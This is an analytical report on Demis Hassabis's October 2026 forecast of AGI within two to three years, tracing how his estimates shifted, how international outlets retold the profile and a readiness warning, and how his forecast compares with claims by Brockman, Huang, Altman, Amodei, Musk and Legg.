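# Reactions to Demis Hassabis's October 2026 AGI forecast and the debate over whether society is ready

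## What Hassabis forecast and how his estimate has moved

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. This was sooner than he had previously estimated. AGI is AI with human-level ability across the whole range of mental tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say openly that they are trying to build it, and their leaders often say when they expect to succeed, an estimate researchers call a timeline. Hassabis's statement started a debate about whether his date is believable and whether governments, economies and the public would be ready for AGI.

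Hassabis was a chess prodigy as a child, then designed video games and trained as a neuroscientist. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, according to SmarterX's *Hassabis and Dean Headline Google AI Leadership Changes*. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his best-known scientific work, AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a conversation at Stanford University's business school (transcript in McDowell 2026), Hassabis said DeepMind's original business plan was to solve intelligence, by which the founders meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else.

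Hassabis ran Google DeepMind as chief executive until August 2026, when he gave up the daily running of the laboratory to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company he founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who heads both Google and Alphabet, announced the change to staff. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, they explained it as a way to free Hassabis for the larger questions around AGI, which he told colleagues he felt was "close at hand". Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over the Gemini models and now reports to Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell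 about 5% on the news.

Hassabis's new job affects how much weight his October forecast deserves. He still advises on models and research, so he presumably sees work that outsiders do not and has unusually good information about how near AGI is. But he is no longer responsible for delivering the models, and Pichai describes his role as shaping the future of AGI. That role also gives him reasons to want the public to think about AGI now.

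### The October profile

The forecast appeared in a profile by the journalist Ben Cohen, who interviewed Hassabis, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the piece. The profile marked his selection by the Journal's magazine as its technology innovator for 2026. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, a report for India's Free Press Journal, lists him among seven winners of the magazine's Innovator Awards, with a ceremony in New York on 29 October. Much of the profile concerns his ambitions for science. He wants to work with AGI systems and human physicists on the next level of physics, and he thinks curing cancer is hard but possible. He also spoke about society's need to prepare and the danger of regulating too early.

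"It's soon," Hassabis said of AGI. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The profile gives his new estimate as two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026.

*Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. This definition is stricter than the phrase "human-level" may suggest, since a system that matched an average office worker at office work would not meet it. Hassabis told the podcast host Harry Stebbings in April 2026, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, that the human brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible, so the definition should include everything a human mind can do.

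He has kept to this definition throughout the period in which he made these forecasts. He gave nearly the same one in January 2025, and at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he said that his definition "has never changed", as translated in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Forecasters can bring their AGI dates closer by quietly requiring less of AGI, but nothing in Hassabis's stated definition suggests that he did so.

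### The Einstein test

If AGI has to match the human mind, it has to match the best work people have done. Hassabis has proposed a test for that part of the definition, the capacity for original thought.

A language model trained on the modern internet has processed many explanations of relativity, so its ability to explain the theory is no evidence that it could have discovered it. For his test, Hassabis would instead train a system only on what people knew shortly before one of Einstein's discoveries. The system would have the experimental puzzles and mathematics available to Einstein, but no text that solves the puzzles. If it then arrived at the theory by itself, it could not have done so by remembering the answer.

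Hassabis described the idea well before it had a fixed form. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that an AGI should be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. He asked, without giving a cut-off date, whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and whether a program that plays the board game Go at world-champion level could have invented the game.

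Later reports do give a cut-off year, but they differ on which. Asia Business Daily has the clearest wording from Hassabis himself, quoting him in New Delhi as proposing to train a system "only on knowledge available up to 1911". The target in that version is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. Kanchwala describes the test in the same way. InternetUA and 程 (2026) instead give a cut-off of 1901 and make the target the papers Einstein published in 1905. 程's article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, lists the papers' subjects as special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and the equation E=mc². It also dates the 1901 version to February, which does not fit the words quoted from New Delhi.

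The most likely explanation is that Hassabis has used both. In July 2026 he told the news site Semafor that real creativity meant a new hypothesis of the kind Einstein produced in 1905. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a summary of that interview, gives the cut-off as 1901, though not in a quotation. The 1901 version therefore seems to have been circulating by the summer, and it is probably the one in Cohen's profile.

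The two versions test different things. A system trained on material up to 1911 would already have special relativity and Einstein's first steps towards a theory of gravity, leaving one very deep theory to find. With a 1901 cut-off, it would have neither and would need to make several discoveries in separate branches of physics.

Either version would be hard to run. Modern prefaces, notes and misdated scans can easily introduce later knowledge into old material, and a careless question could point the system towards the answer. Much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of originality. The test also covers only part of the definition. A system could rediscover relativity and still fail at ordinary tasks, and almost all humans would fail the test even though they are generally intelligent. The test is best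 read as a statement of how much Hassabis expects from AGI. On that reading, his October forecast is bold, because it means he expects that within three years a machine will be capable of the kind of thinking that produced relativity.

### The forecasts in calendar years

A forecast of "three to five years" refers to different years depending on when it was made. Adding the stated number of years to the date on which Hassabis spoke makes his forecasts comparable. This requires a reliable list of what he said and when, and some of the entries should be treated with care.

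In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away". Less than two months later his estimate was five to ten years. Asia Business Daily's *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years"* dates it to a press briefing in London on 17 March 2025 and words it loosely, reporting that many capabilities would come to the fore over five to ten years and that the field would move towards what he calls AGI. Burleigh (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years before*, reported the full range but gave only the lower end in the headline. At a conference in San Francisco on 4 December 2025, he said more plainly that AGI was "5 to 10 years away", as quoted in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). In January 2026 he gave Kantrowitz a second interview, at the World Economic Forum's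 meeting in Davos. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his estimate there as five to ten years at the earliest.

Two transcripts differ on what appears to be the same sentence from Hassabis's speech at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February. He said that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years" according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), or "maybe in the next five to eight years" according to CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*. So 2031 could be either the latest or the earliest date he meant. The Digital Watch transcript garbles Hassabis's name, so its numbers may be wrong too, and Kanchwala also mentions a longer window at the summit. By April, however, Hassabis was giving AGI a very good chance of arriving within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site known in English as The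 Paper.

The Stanford conversation took place in May, in the same week as Google's developer conference, but Stanford published the transcript on 18 June. 澎湃新闻 dates the conversation to June and reports an estimate of three to five years, give or take one. The automated transcript prints the estimate as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which makes sense only as the year 2030. Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, based on an interview shortly after the conference, confirms that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible. So there was no separate June forecast. The table leaves out the "2 to 5 years" in The AI Corner's July headline because no quotation from Hassabis supports it.

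| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| 17 March 2025 | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 | Asia Business Daily |
| 4 December 2025 | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years at the earliest | January 2031 to January 2036, or later | heise online |
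| 19 February 2026 | Within five years, or five to eight years | By February 2031, or February 2031 to February 2034 | Digital Watch; CEOInterviews |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within five years | By April 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

Many headlines used 2028, the earliest year in the October window. About ten weeks of the window, or a fifth of it, fall in 2028, and the rest falls in 2029. Some accounts worked out the dates and gave both years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), for example, has "as early as 2028" in its headline and 2028 or 2029 in its text.

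The earliest date in Hassabis's forecast changed little between May and October. In May he already thought AGI possible in 2029, and the October window opens only about three months before that year begins. The main change was to the latest date, since in May he allowed for 2030 and 2031 and by October he had dropped both. Some of the apparent acceleration is due to the passage of time, since a person who says "three to five years" in January and does not change their mind should say roughly "two to four" by October.

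Hassabis made the larger revision earlier in the year. Between Davos in January and Stanford in May, the start of his forecast window moved about two years earlier and the end about four years earlier. This also casts doubt on the profile's account of a drop from "three to five years" to "two to three". The profile dates the three-to-five-year estimate to the start of 2026, when Hassabis was still saying five to ten. The closest dated match is his May forecast, which works out to roughly three to five years.

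Hassabis's estimate has moved both later and earlier. The window he gave in October 2026 falls entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, which opened nine months earlier, in January 2028, and closed three months later. Between those two interviews, he moved the opening of the window two to three years later and then moved it earlier again. Someone who heard only those two interviews would conclude that he had barely changed his mind in 21 months, apart from becoming more precise.

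These ranges are too rough for fine comparisons. Hassabis gave them in speech, several of them to an interviewer pressing for a number, and qualified them with "maybe" or "probably". He did not say how likely AGI was to arrive within a given range, and the January 2025 and March 2025 figures may differ partly because he was answering slightly different questions.

### His reasons for the shorter estimate

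Hassabis explained his forecast more fully in May than in October. He told Axios that it reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions with little supervision. At Stanford he said that agents had become useful in people's work during 2026. He said he was persuaded by the combined effect of several developments that had arrived sooner than he expected.

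This is reasonable evidence for a shorter timeline, but Hassabis has also said that some pieces of AGI are still missing. In December 2025 he guessed that AGI would need larger models and one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) records him expressing the same view at Davos in January, and Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy* quotes him that month saying that the problem of getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". In May he sounded more confident, telling the Stanford audience that the leading laboratories could see what was still missing and were working on it, but he did not say that they had found any of the missing pieces.

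Hassabis told Axios that he chose terms such as "foothills of the singularity" partly to be provocative, so that governments and economists would take the prospect of AGI seriously. He had used the phrase at Google's conference to mean the start of the new era that AGI would bring. He was talking about his wording rather than his dates, and at Stanford he criticised other AI leaders for sounding far too certain. Still, a forecaster who wants people to act quickly has some incentive to favour the earlier dates he finds plausible.

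There is much less evidence about why Hassabis shortened his estimate further between May and October. 24matins credits progress in agents, but takes that explanation from the May interview. 澎湃新闻 suggests that progress at Isomorphic Labs was one reason, citing the $2.1 billion the company raised in May and its plan to begin its first human trial by the end of 2026. It quotes nothing from Hassabis to support this, and the connection would be a strange one for him to make, since he told the Stanford audience that specialised systems such as AlphaFold can deliver medical advances without AGI. Hunt, writing on the day the news broke, called the technical progress behind the new estimate an open question. The published accounts of Cohen's profile mention no model, experiment or test result that would answer it.

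## How news outlets reported the forecast and the readiness warning

Between 21 and 25 October 2026, news sites retold the Wall Street Journal's profile of Hassabis in at least five languages. All reported that he expects AGI in two to three years, and most quoted him saying that it is coming soon. Some also linked the forecast to a warning that governments, economies and the public are not prepared for AGI. The warning is harder to trace than the forecast because journalists often put Hassabis's older remarks on readiness next to his new forecast.

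### Dates and headlines

Most headlines gave the forecast as a number of years away, as Hassabis had. Hunt used "two to three years" in his headline for the news site El-Balad.com, and Dobler (2026) did the same in *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor*, for the German online magazine Dr. Web. In China, The Paper's headline gave both the new range and the old one of three to five years.

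Two other headlines used opposite ends of Hassabis's range. Kanchwala's headline in the Free Press Journal reported that he expects AGI "within three years", the latest he allowed for. The 24matins headline reported that it could arrive as early as 2028. Both are accurate, but people who read only the headlines could come away with dates a year apart.

| Account | Published | Headline, in English | Timing given | Added to the profile |
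|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 21 October | Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years | Two to three years | A closing comment on institutions |
| Kanchwala | 22 October | "It's Soon": AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years | Roughly 2028 or 2029 | A security warning from Dublin and a rival's 2025 forecast |
| InternetUA | 23 October | "It's soon": head of Google DeepMind changes forecast for general AI | Two to three years | Google DeepMind's new institute |
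| 24matins | 23 October | Demis Hassabis predicts the arrival of AGI as early as 2028 | 2028 or 2029 | Older interviews and everyday uses of AGI |
| Dobler | 24 October | Hassabis brings his AGI forecast forward to two to three years | Two to three years | EU rules and deadlines for firms |
| 程 | 25 October | Hassabis, pulled from the shelves by Google, changes his tune on AGI | Two to three years | Other AI leaders' claims about AGI |

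Translation also changed how sure Hassabis sounds. 24matins and InternetUA both write that AGI could appear in that time. 程 opens with a much firmer statement, in quotation marks, that AGI will have fully arrived within two to three years. The English-language accounts quote nothing so definite from him. They quote him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer", which describes an estimate that is still changing. 程's opening line is probably a summary of his view rather than a direct quotation.

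### Where the readiness warning came from

None of these headlines contains the readiness warning. Hunt, Kanchwala and InternetUA each quote several of Hassabis's remarks to the Journal, on subjects from physics to working in the middle of the night, but none quotes him saying that society is unprepared. This omission is stronger evidence than usual that he didn't say so to the Journal, because such a warning from a Nobel laureate would make an obvious headline and reporters would probably have used it.

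The remarks they do quote about risk are calmer. Hunt reports that Hassabis considers the risks of AI profound but expects neither complete "disaster" nor complete "nirvana". Hassabis prefers to look for solutions and thinks people who have not found one probably need to work harder.

Only one October account, 程's, attributes the warning to Hassabis. Under a subheading about standing at the foot of the singularity, 程 calls the world's lack of preparation frightening. In the next sentence, 程 writes that Hassabis pointed out that the public is not at all prepared for what AGI may do to social values, the way economies distribute wealth, and human existence. The Chinese portal ifeng, which carries the article, uses that sentence as its summary.

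The readiness sentence is probably a paraphrase, and perhaps a loose one. 程 puts a colon before Hassabis's quotations on his timeline and on regulation, but not before this sentence. 程 also seems to expand on the profile elsewhere. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis wants more from AGI than strong scores on narrow tests, whereas 程 names three of the tests and describes him as dismissing the whole industry's pursuit of them. 程 also turns the short remark about disaster and nirvana into a passage on the futility of arguing over whether AI will destroy the world or create a utopia. Some of this detail may come from the profile, but the pattern makes it plausible that what Hassabis said about readiness was also milder than 程's version.

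InternetUA may have reported the same remark. It writes that Hassabis admits researchers concentrated on building AGI and gave less attention to its consequences, and that he now wants people to discuss which values AGI should uphold, how it will change social institutions and how it will benefit people. These topics overlap with 程's list. If both writers were paraphrasing the same passage, they disagree about whom Hassabis was criticising, since he faults researchers in the Ukrainian version and the public in the Chinese one. But InternetUA does not quote him directly either, and it places the admission just before a description of the new DeepMind Institute, so the remark may come from the institute's launch instead of the interview.

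The two versions also suggest different remedies. 程 follows the remark about the unprepared public with Hassabis's objections to new regulation, then with his reported view that AI can best overcome the public's fear of it by curing serious diseases. Cures would make people more willing to accept AGI but would do little to prepare courts, tax systems or labour markets for it.

Two other writers raise the question of readiness themselves. 24matins asks below its headline whether we are ready. To show urgency from Hassabis himself, it draws on his May interview with Axios, which it identifies as the source. Hunt is less careful about attribution. He ends by explaining that when Hassabis says "It's soon", he means that institutions may have only the next few years to decide how to use, govern and contain such systems. This is a reasonable inference from a short timeline, but Hunt quotes nothing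 from Hassabis about institutions.

Hassabis's clearest statement in his own words dates from the spring, when he said "We don't have long to prepare" in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published in June. Axios reported in late May that, according to Hassabis, society had only a few years left to prepare for AGI, but this was Axios's summary, and the report directly quoted only his phrase "foothills of the singularity". The Stanford remark is therefore better evidence that the warning is his. It is also narrower than the claim that society is not ready, because it concerns how much time is left, not what governments or the public have done so far.

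Hassabis told Axios that he was being provocative on purpose. One commentator, Parekh, noticed this and called the references to the foothills "well designed" in *AI*, a newsletter post about the interview. Parekh was used to such talk from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not expected it from Google.

By July, the consumer technology press was covering the message too. TechRadar ran *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, with a headline that also quotes him on a "precious window before AGI arrives" and says it is all starting to feel a bit like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

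In April 2025, 18 months before the October forecast, *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025), a DailyAI article, quoted Hassabis in its headline as saying "Society's Not Ready". His estimate then was still five to ten years. A headline is weak evidence for anyone's exact words. But if Hassabis was already giving roughly this warning when he thought AGI might be a decade away, its appearance beside a much shorter forecast does not show that he has become more alarmed.

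Kanchwala, citing the news site Trending Topics, reports that Hassabis gave a different warning in October at the International AI Summit in Dublin, shortly before the profile appeared. He said the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. This warning about inadequate preparation is more specific than anything in the accounts of the profile, but it concerns the security of AI systems, not whether society could cope with AGI.

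Articles that present the forecast and the readiness warning as one announcement are probably combining statements that Hassabis made months apart. The only evidence that he gave both to the Journal is one sentence in 程's article that doesn't quote him. Combining them is still fair to his views, since a shorter timeline makes his spring warning more pressing and nothing in the October coverage suggests that he has withdrawn it.

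### Other changes in the retelling

The accounts give conflicting impressions of what Hassabis thinks about regulation. Kanchwala quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". In 程's longer version, Hassabis says it is completely wrong to regulate something now, when people do not yet fully understand it. InternetUA omits the remark and instead reports his proposal for independent tests of the most powerful models 30 days before their release, which could become a condition for selling them in the United States.

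程's article makes Hassabis look like an opponent of regulation, while InternetUA's makes him look like a supporter of compulsory testing. He could consistently hold both views if he objects to detailed rules on a technology that is still changing but not to required testing. Neither article gives readers enough information to tell whether that is his position. Kanchwala did notice a similar tension, writing that the remark on regulation "sits uneasily" with the warning in Dublin.

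The outlets differed on the role of the Einstein test as well as its cut-off year. InternetUA presents it as one of Hassabis's criteria for AGI. 程 treats it as the whole standard, saying that only a system that passes deserves the word "general" in AGI. 程 also calls it a Turing test for a new era, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Hunt and 24matins leave the test out, and 24matins says that no universal test for AGI exists but does not mention that Hassabis has proposed one.

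InternetUA's headline calls Hassabis the head of Google DeepMind, more than two months after he gave up running it, although the article describes him as a co-founder. Hunt mentions a leadership shuffle and a new role without saying what the role is, and argues that the forecast deserves attention because Hassabis is still involved in the effort to build AGI. 程 gives both of his new titles correctly.

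### Consumers, companies and competing claims

24matins wrote for people who already use AI products. Its article explains AGI by comparing it with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and describes a hypothetical assistant that could compare prices, coordinate diaries and book a holiday with almost no help. At work, such a system would take on more research, analysis and administration. The article also mentions risks to jobs and privacy, and the mistakes that more autonomous systems could make.

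These examples make the forecast easy to picture, but they understate it. An assistant that books holidays would be a better version of the agents that 24matins describes in the same article as existing technology. AGI as Hassabis defines it would have to do far more. InternetUA conveys this better by devoting much of its coverage to his scientific plans, including his wish to make physics one of the first uses of AGI.

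Dr. Web treated the news as a business story and listed Dobler's article in its section on companies and strategy. According to its summary, the article explains what the European Union's AI Act has to do with the forecast and which deadlines apply to firms. The forecast gives business readers an occasion to check these deadlines, which are set by law and do not depend on when AGI arrives.

程's article for QbitAI is the only one of these accounts written as satire. Its headline describes Hassabis's change of job with the word Chinese shops and app stores use for withdrawing a product from sale, but 程 mainly mocks the industry's habit of announcing AGI. Right after giving the new forecast, 程 remarks that the neighbours' AGI arrived last month, apparently a dig at OpenAI, whose president had declared in September that humanity had entered the AGI era. Later 程 asks whether AGI has come and answers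 with a pun on *Rulai*, a Chinese title of the Buddha that can also be read as "as if it had come".

Along with the jokes, 程 makes the serious point that ordinary people can hardly tell how far the most advanced AI has really got, and compares the repeated announcements to the story of the boy who cried wolf. 程 takes Hassabis more seriously than his competitors because his definition of AGI is more demanding than theirs. The joking tone doesn't represent Chinese coverage in general, since The Paper reported the same forecast soberly.

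程 presents the forecast alongside the views of seven other prominent people in AI, but not as replies to it. Those with dates are all from September. Kanchwala compares Hassabis only with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, using remarks from January 2025. Hunt, 24matins and InternetUA quote only Hassabis on when AGI will arrive. None of these five articles reports how the public responded.

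## AI leaders who expect AGI as soon, or say it is already here

Several people who run large AI companies had already given earlier dates for AGI when the Journal published Hassabis's forecast. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived. They spoke more than six weeks before the profile appeared, so they were not replying to it, but Hassabis's forecast of two to three years looked cautious beside their claims. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have made further statements since October, on other occasions.

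### Brockman and Huang

Brockman made his claim on 3 September, at a press briefing for the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative in the rest of his remarks. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".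 Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI. The claim is best read as Brockman's own opinion, which he was willing to have reported.

His main evidence was Astra's ability to use a computer. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's researchers had talked since the company's earliest days about an agent that would use a screen, keyboard and mouse as people do. Until recently, engineers had to write a separate connection for each program they wanted a model to use. An agent that can operate software designed for people doesn't need those connections, and could in principle attempt almost any desk job. This ability fits OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", better than it fits Hassabis's.

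The results Franzen reports are strong but uneven. On part of OSWorld 2.0, which tests the kind of everyday computer work at the centre of Brockman's case, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra did far better in mathematics, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems.

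Astra also scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Franzen warns against comparing this directly with other models' scores, because OpenAI ran Astra with its own supporting software. In August, Nvidia showed how much such software can matter when it reported 100% on the test's public problems with a system built around a model.

Three days after Brockman's announcement, Huang congratulated OpenAI in a post on X, writing, "AGI has arrived." He also wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*).

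程 reports instead that Huang said "now" on a podcast on 6 September and then qualified it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* shows that the exchange took place in March. The podcast's host, Lex Fridman, proposed defining AGI as an AI able to build and run a technology company worth a billion dollars, and asked whether it might arrive within 5 to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Drops A Bombshell*. In Huang's view, an AI that made a popular app and earned a billion dollars would qualify even if the company then shut down.

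He limited the claim in the same conversation, putting the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", according to TechSpot. At a 2023 conference he was still forecasting when AGI would come, and Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* treats the March remarks as a change of position.

Huang has since used other standards. On a call with investors on 26 August, he said "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", then dismissed such milestones as "kind of senseless". At the All-In Summit in September he again agreed that AGI had arrived. Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋发声* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, says he explained that he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that the car is already superintelligent within that narrow domain. This standard drops the requirement that AGI be general, so a chess program would have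 met it in the 1990s. Huang's claim therefore hardly conflicts with Hassabis's forecast, since the two men are describing different things.

### Altman, Amodei and Musk

Altman has been less consistent than Brockman about whether the term AGI matters. He said OpenAI could have an AGI-level system inside the company by the end of 2026, according to ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, a Ukrainian report. But *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that he told a podcast a few days before the Astra launch that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an irrelevant marketing term. Hermes is a weak source, a blog that seems to be written by a bot, but the remark would explain why Altman's latest statements are about what comes after AGI.

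At the start of December, Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Moore (2026) reports in *The rate of change has really been astonishing* that Altman thinks we might not be ready for what comes next. In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control.

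Altman gave no date for this. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029, the year that contains most of Hassabis's window. He still expects rapid change, because he thinks models with enough computing power and some way of learning from their results could soon invent things people now consider impossible. He also pointed to companies in which two or three founders direct a huge fleet of AI agents, which he said was not possible on that scale a year earlier.

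Amodei has set out his reasons most fully. He avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that public opinion swings between excitement and disappointment while AI's cognitive abilities rise smoothly. He also described a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, and wrote that within one to two years it might reach the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next".

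In June, Amodei made his forecast conditional on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that powerful AI is likely if these laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means roughly between mid-2027 and mid-2028. As evidence of the pace, he noted that four years earlier models could hardly program at all, and that they now wrote most of the leading AI companies' code.

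In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He published it on 12 September (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). His focus had shifted from how soon powerful AI would come to how to slow its arrival.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, has repeatedly predicted on social media that AI will surpass the smartest humans this year or next, according to 程, who gives no dates for the posts and no reasons for the prediction. This is a very high bar, and Musk has been wrong before about when AI would meet it. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, lists his forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as a miss.

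### Shane Legg's estimate

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, wrote on 25 November 2026 that he sees a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can do. He had long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%.

If both estimates refer to the same threshold, Legg now expects AGI sooner. He wrote about 13 months before the start of 2028. If his 65% is spread evenly over those months, the probability reaches 50% after ten of them, in late September 2027. That would make his median between three months and a little over a year earlier than before, depending on which part of 2028 he originally meant.

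Legg's forecast has a threshold, a probability and a deadline, so it will be easier to check than most of the other statements. It is unclear from the number alone what changed his mind, or how much of the change came from new evidence. His forecast is compatible with Hassabis's, because an AI that matched a typical person in 2027 could still be a year or two away from the full range of human abilities, including the originality that Hassabis requires.

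| Who | When | Claim | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | 3 September 2026 | Personally believes AGI is here | Already reached |
| Huang | 6 September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | Already reached |
| Altman | 2026 | OpenAI could have an AGI-level system internally | By the end of 2026 |
| Musk | By October 2026 | AI surpasses the smartest humans this year or next | By the end of 2027 |
| Legg | 25 November 2026 | 65% chance of minimal AGI | Before 2028 |
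| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Some of the variation in forecast dates comes from different definitions of AGI. Brockman, Huang and Legg all set a lower bar than Hassabis. Musk's bar is at least as high as Hassabis's, and Amodei's probably is too, but both give earlier dates, so they disagree with Hassabis about the speed of progress.

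### The argument they share

Most of these people rely on some version of the argument that AGI must be close because AI has improved steadily for years, now does a growing part of the work of improving itself, and faces no barrier that anyone can identify. Amodei comes closest to stating the whole argument. At the Astra briefing, Brockman's colleague Aidan Clark, a researcher, gave a recent example of AI helping to improve AI. He said that earlier models had played a major role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. He also judged Astra's improvement over Sol to be larger than Sol's improvement over the models before it.

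Steady improvement is the best supported part of these forecasts. Rising test scores give good reason to expect better models in 2028, but they aren't enough to date AGI's arrival, because they don't show which score would amount to AGI or whether the tests cover everything AGI would need.

Forecasts of one or two years depend mostly on the claim that AI systems can do AI research. Such systems could look for whatever current models lack, and each improvement would make the next search faster, so an optimist doesn't need to know what is missing. If AI can't do this research, the forecasts depend on human researchers finding the missing parts in time.

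The evidence for it is substantial but incomplete. Writing most of a laboratory's code and supervising training runs are large parts of AI research, but the work also includes choosing which ideas to test, and experiments still take chips, electricity and time. Sanders notes that, for similar reasons, many researchers doubt a sudden acceleration is close. Huang, who thinks AGI has arrived, describes self-improvement as a set of ordinary engineering methods that companies can test and control. He says it makes models steadily better at solving problems, with no sudden escape from human control.

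The lack of a visible barrier is weak evidence by itself, because researchers often discover a barrier only when they reach it. Amodei would reply that every few months people have announced that AI was "hitting a wall", and they have been wrong each time. That is a fair reason to distrust the next such announcement, but it doesn't rule out a problem that larger models and faster engineering can't solve.

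Hassabis would probably accept the first step of this argument, given his confidence in the industry's technical path and his surprise at how useful agents have become. He would probably reject the last step as stated, since he has said that some pieces of AGI are still missing, including continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. His October forecast makes sense only if he expects human or AI researchers to find these pieces within about three years.

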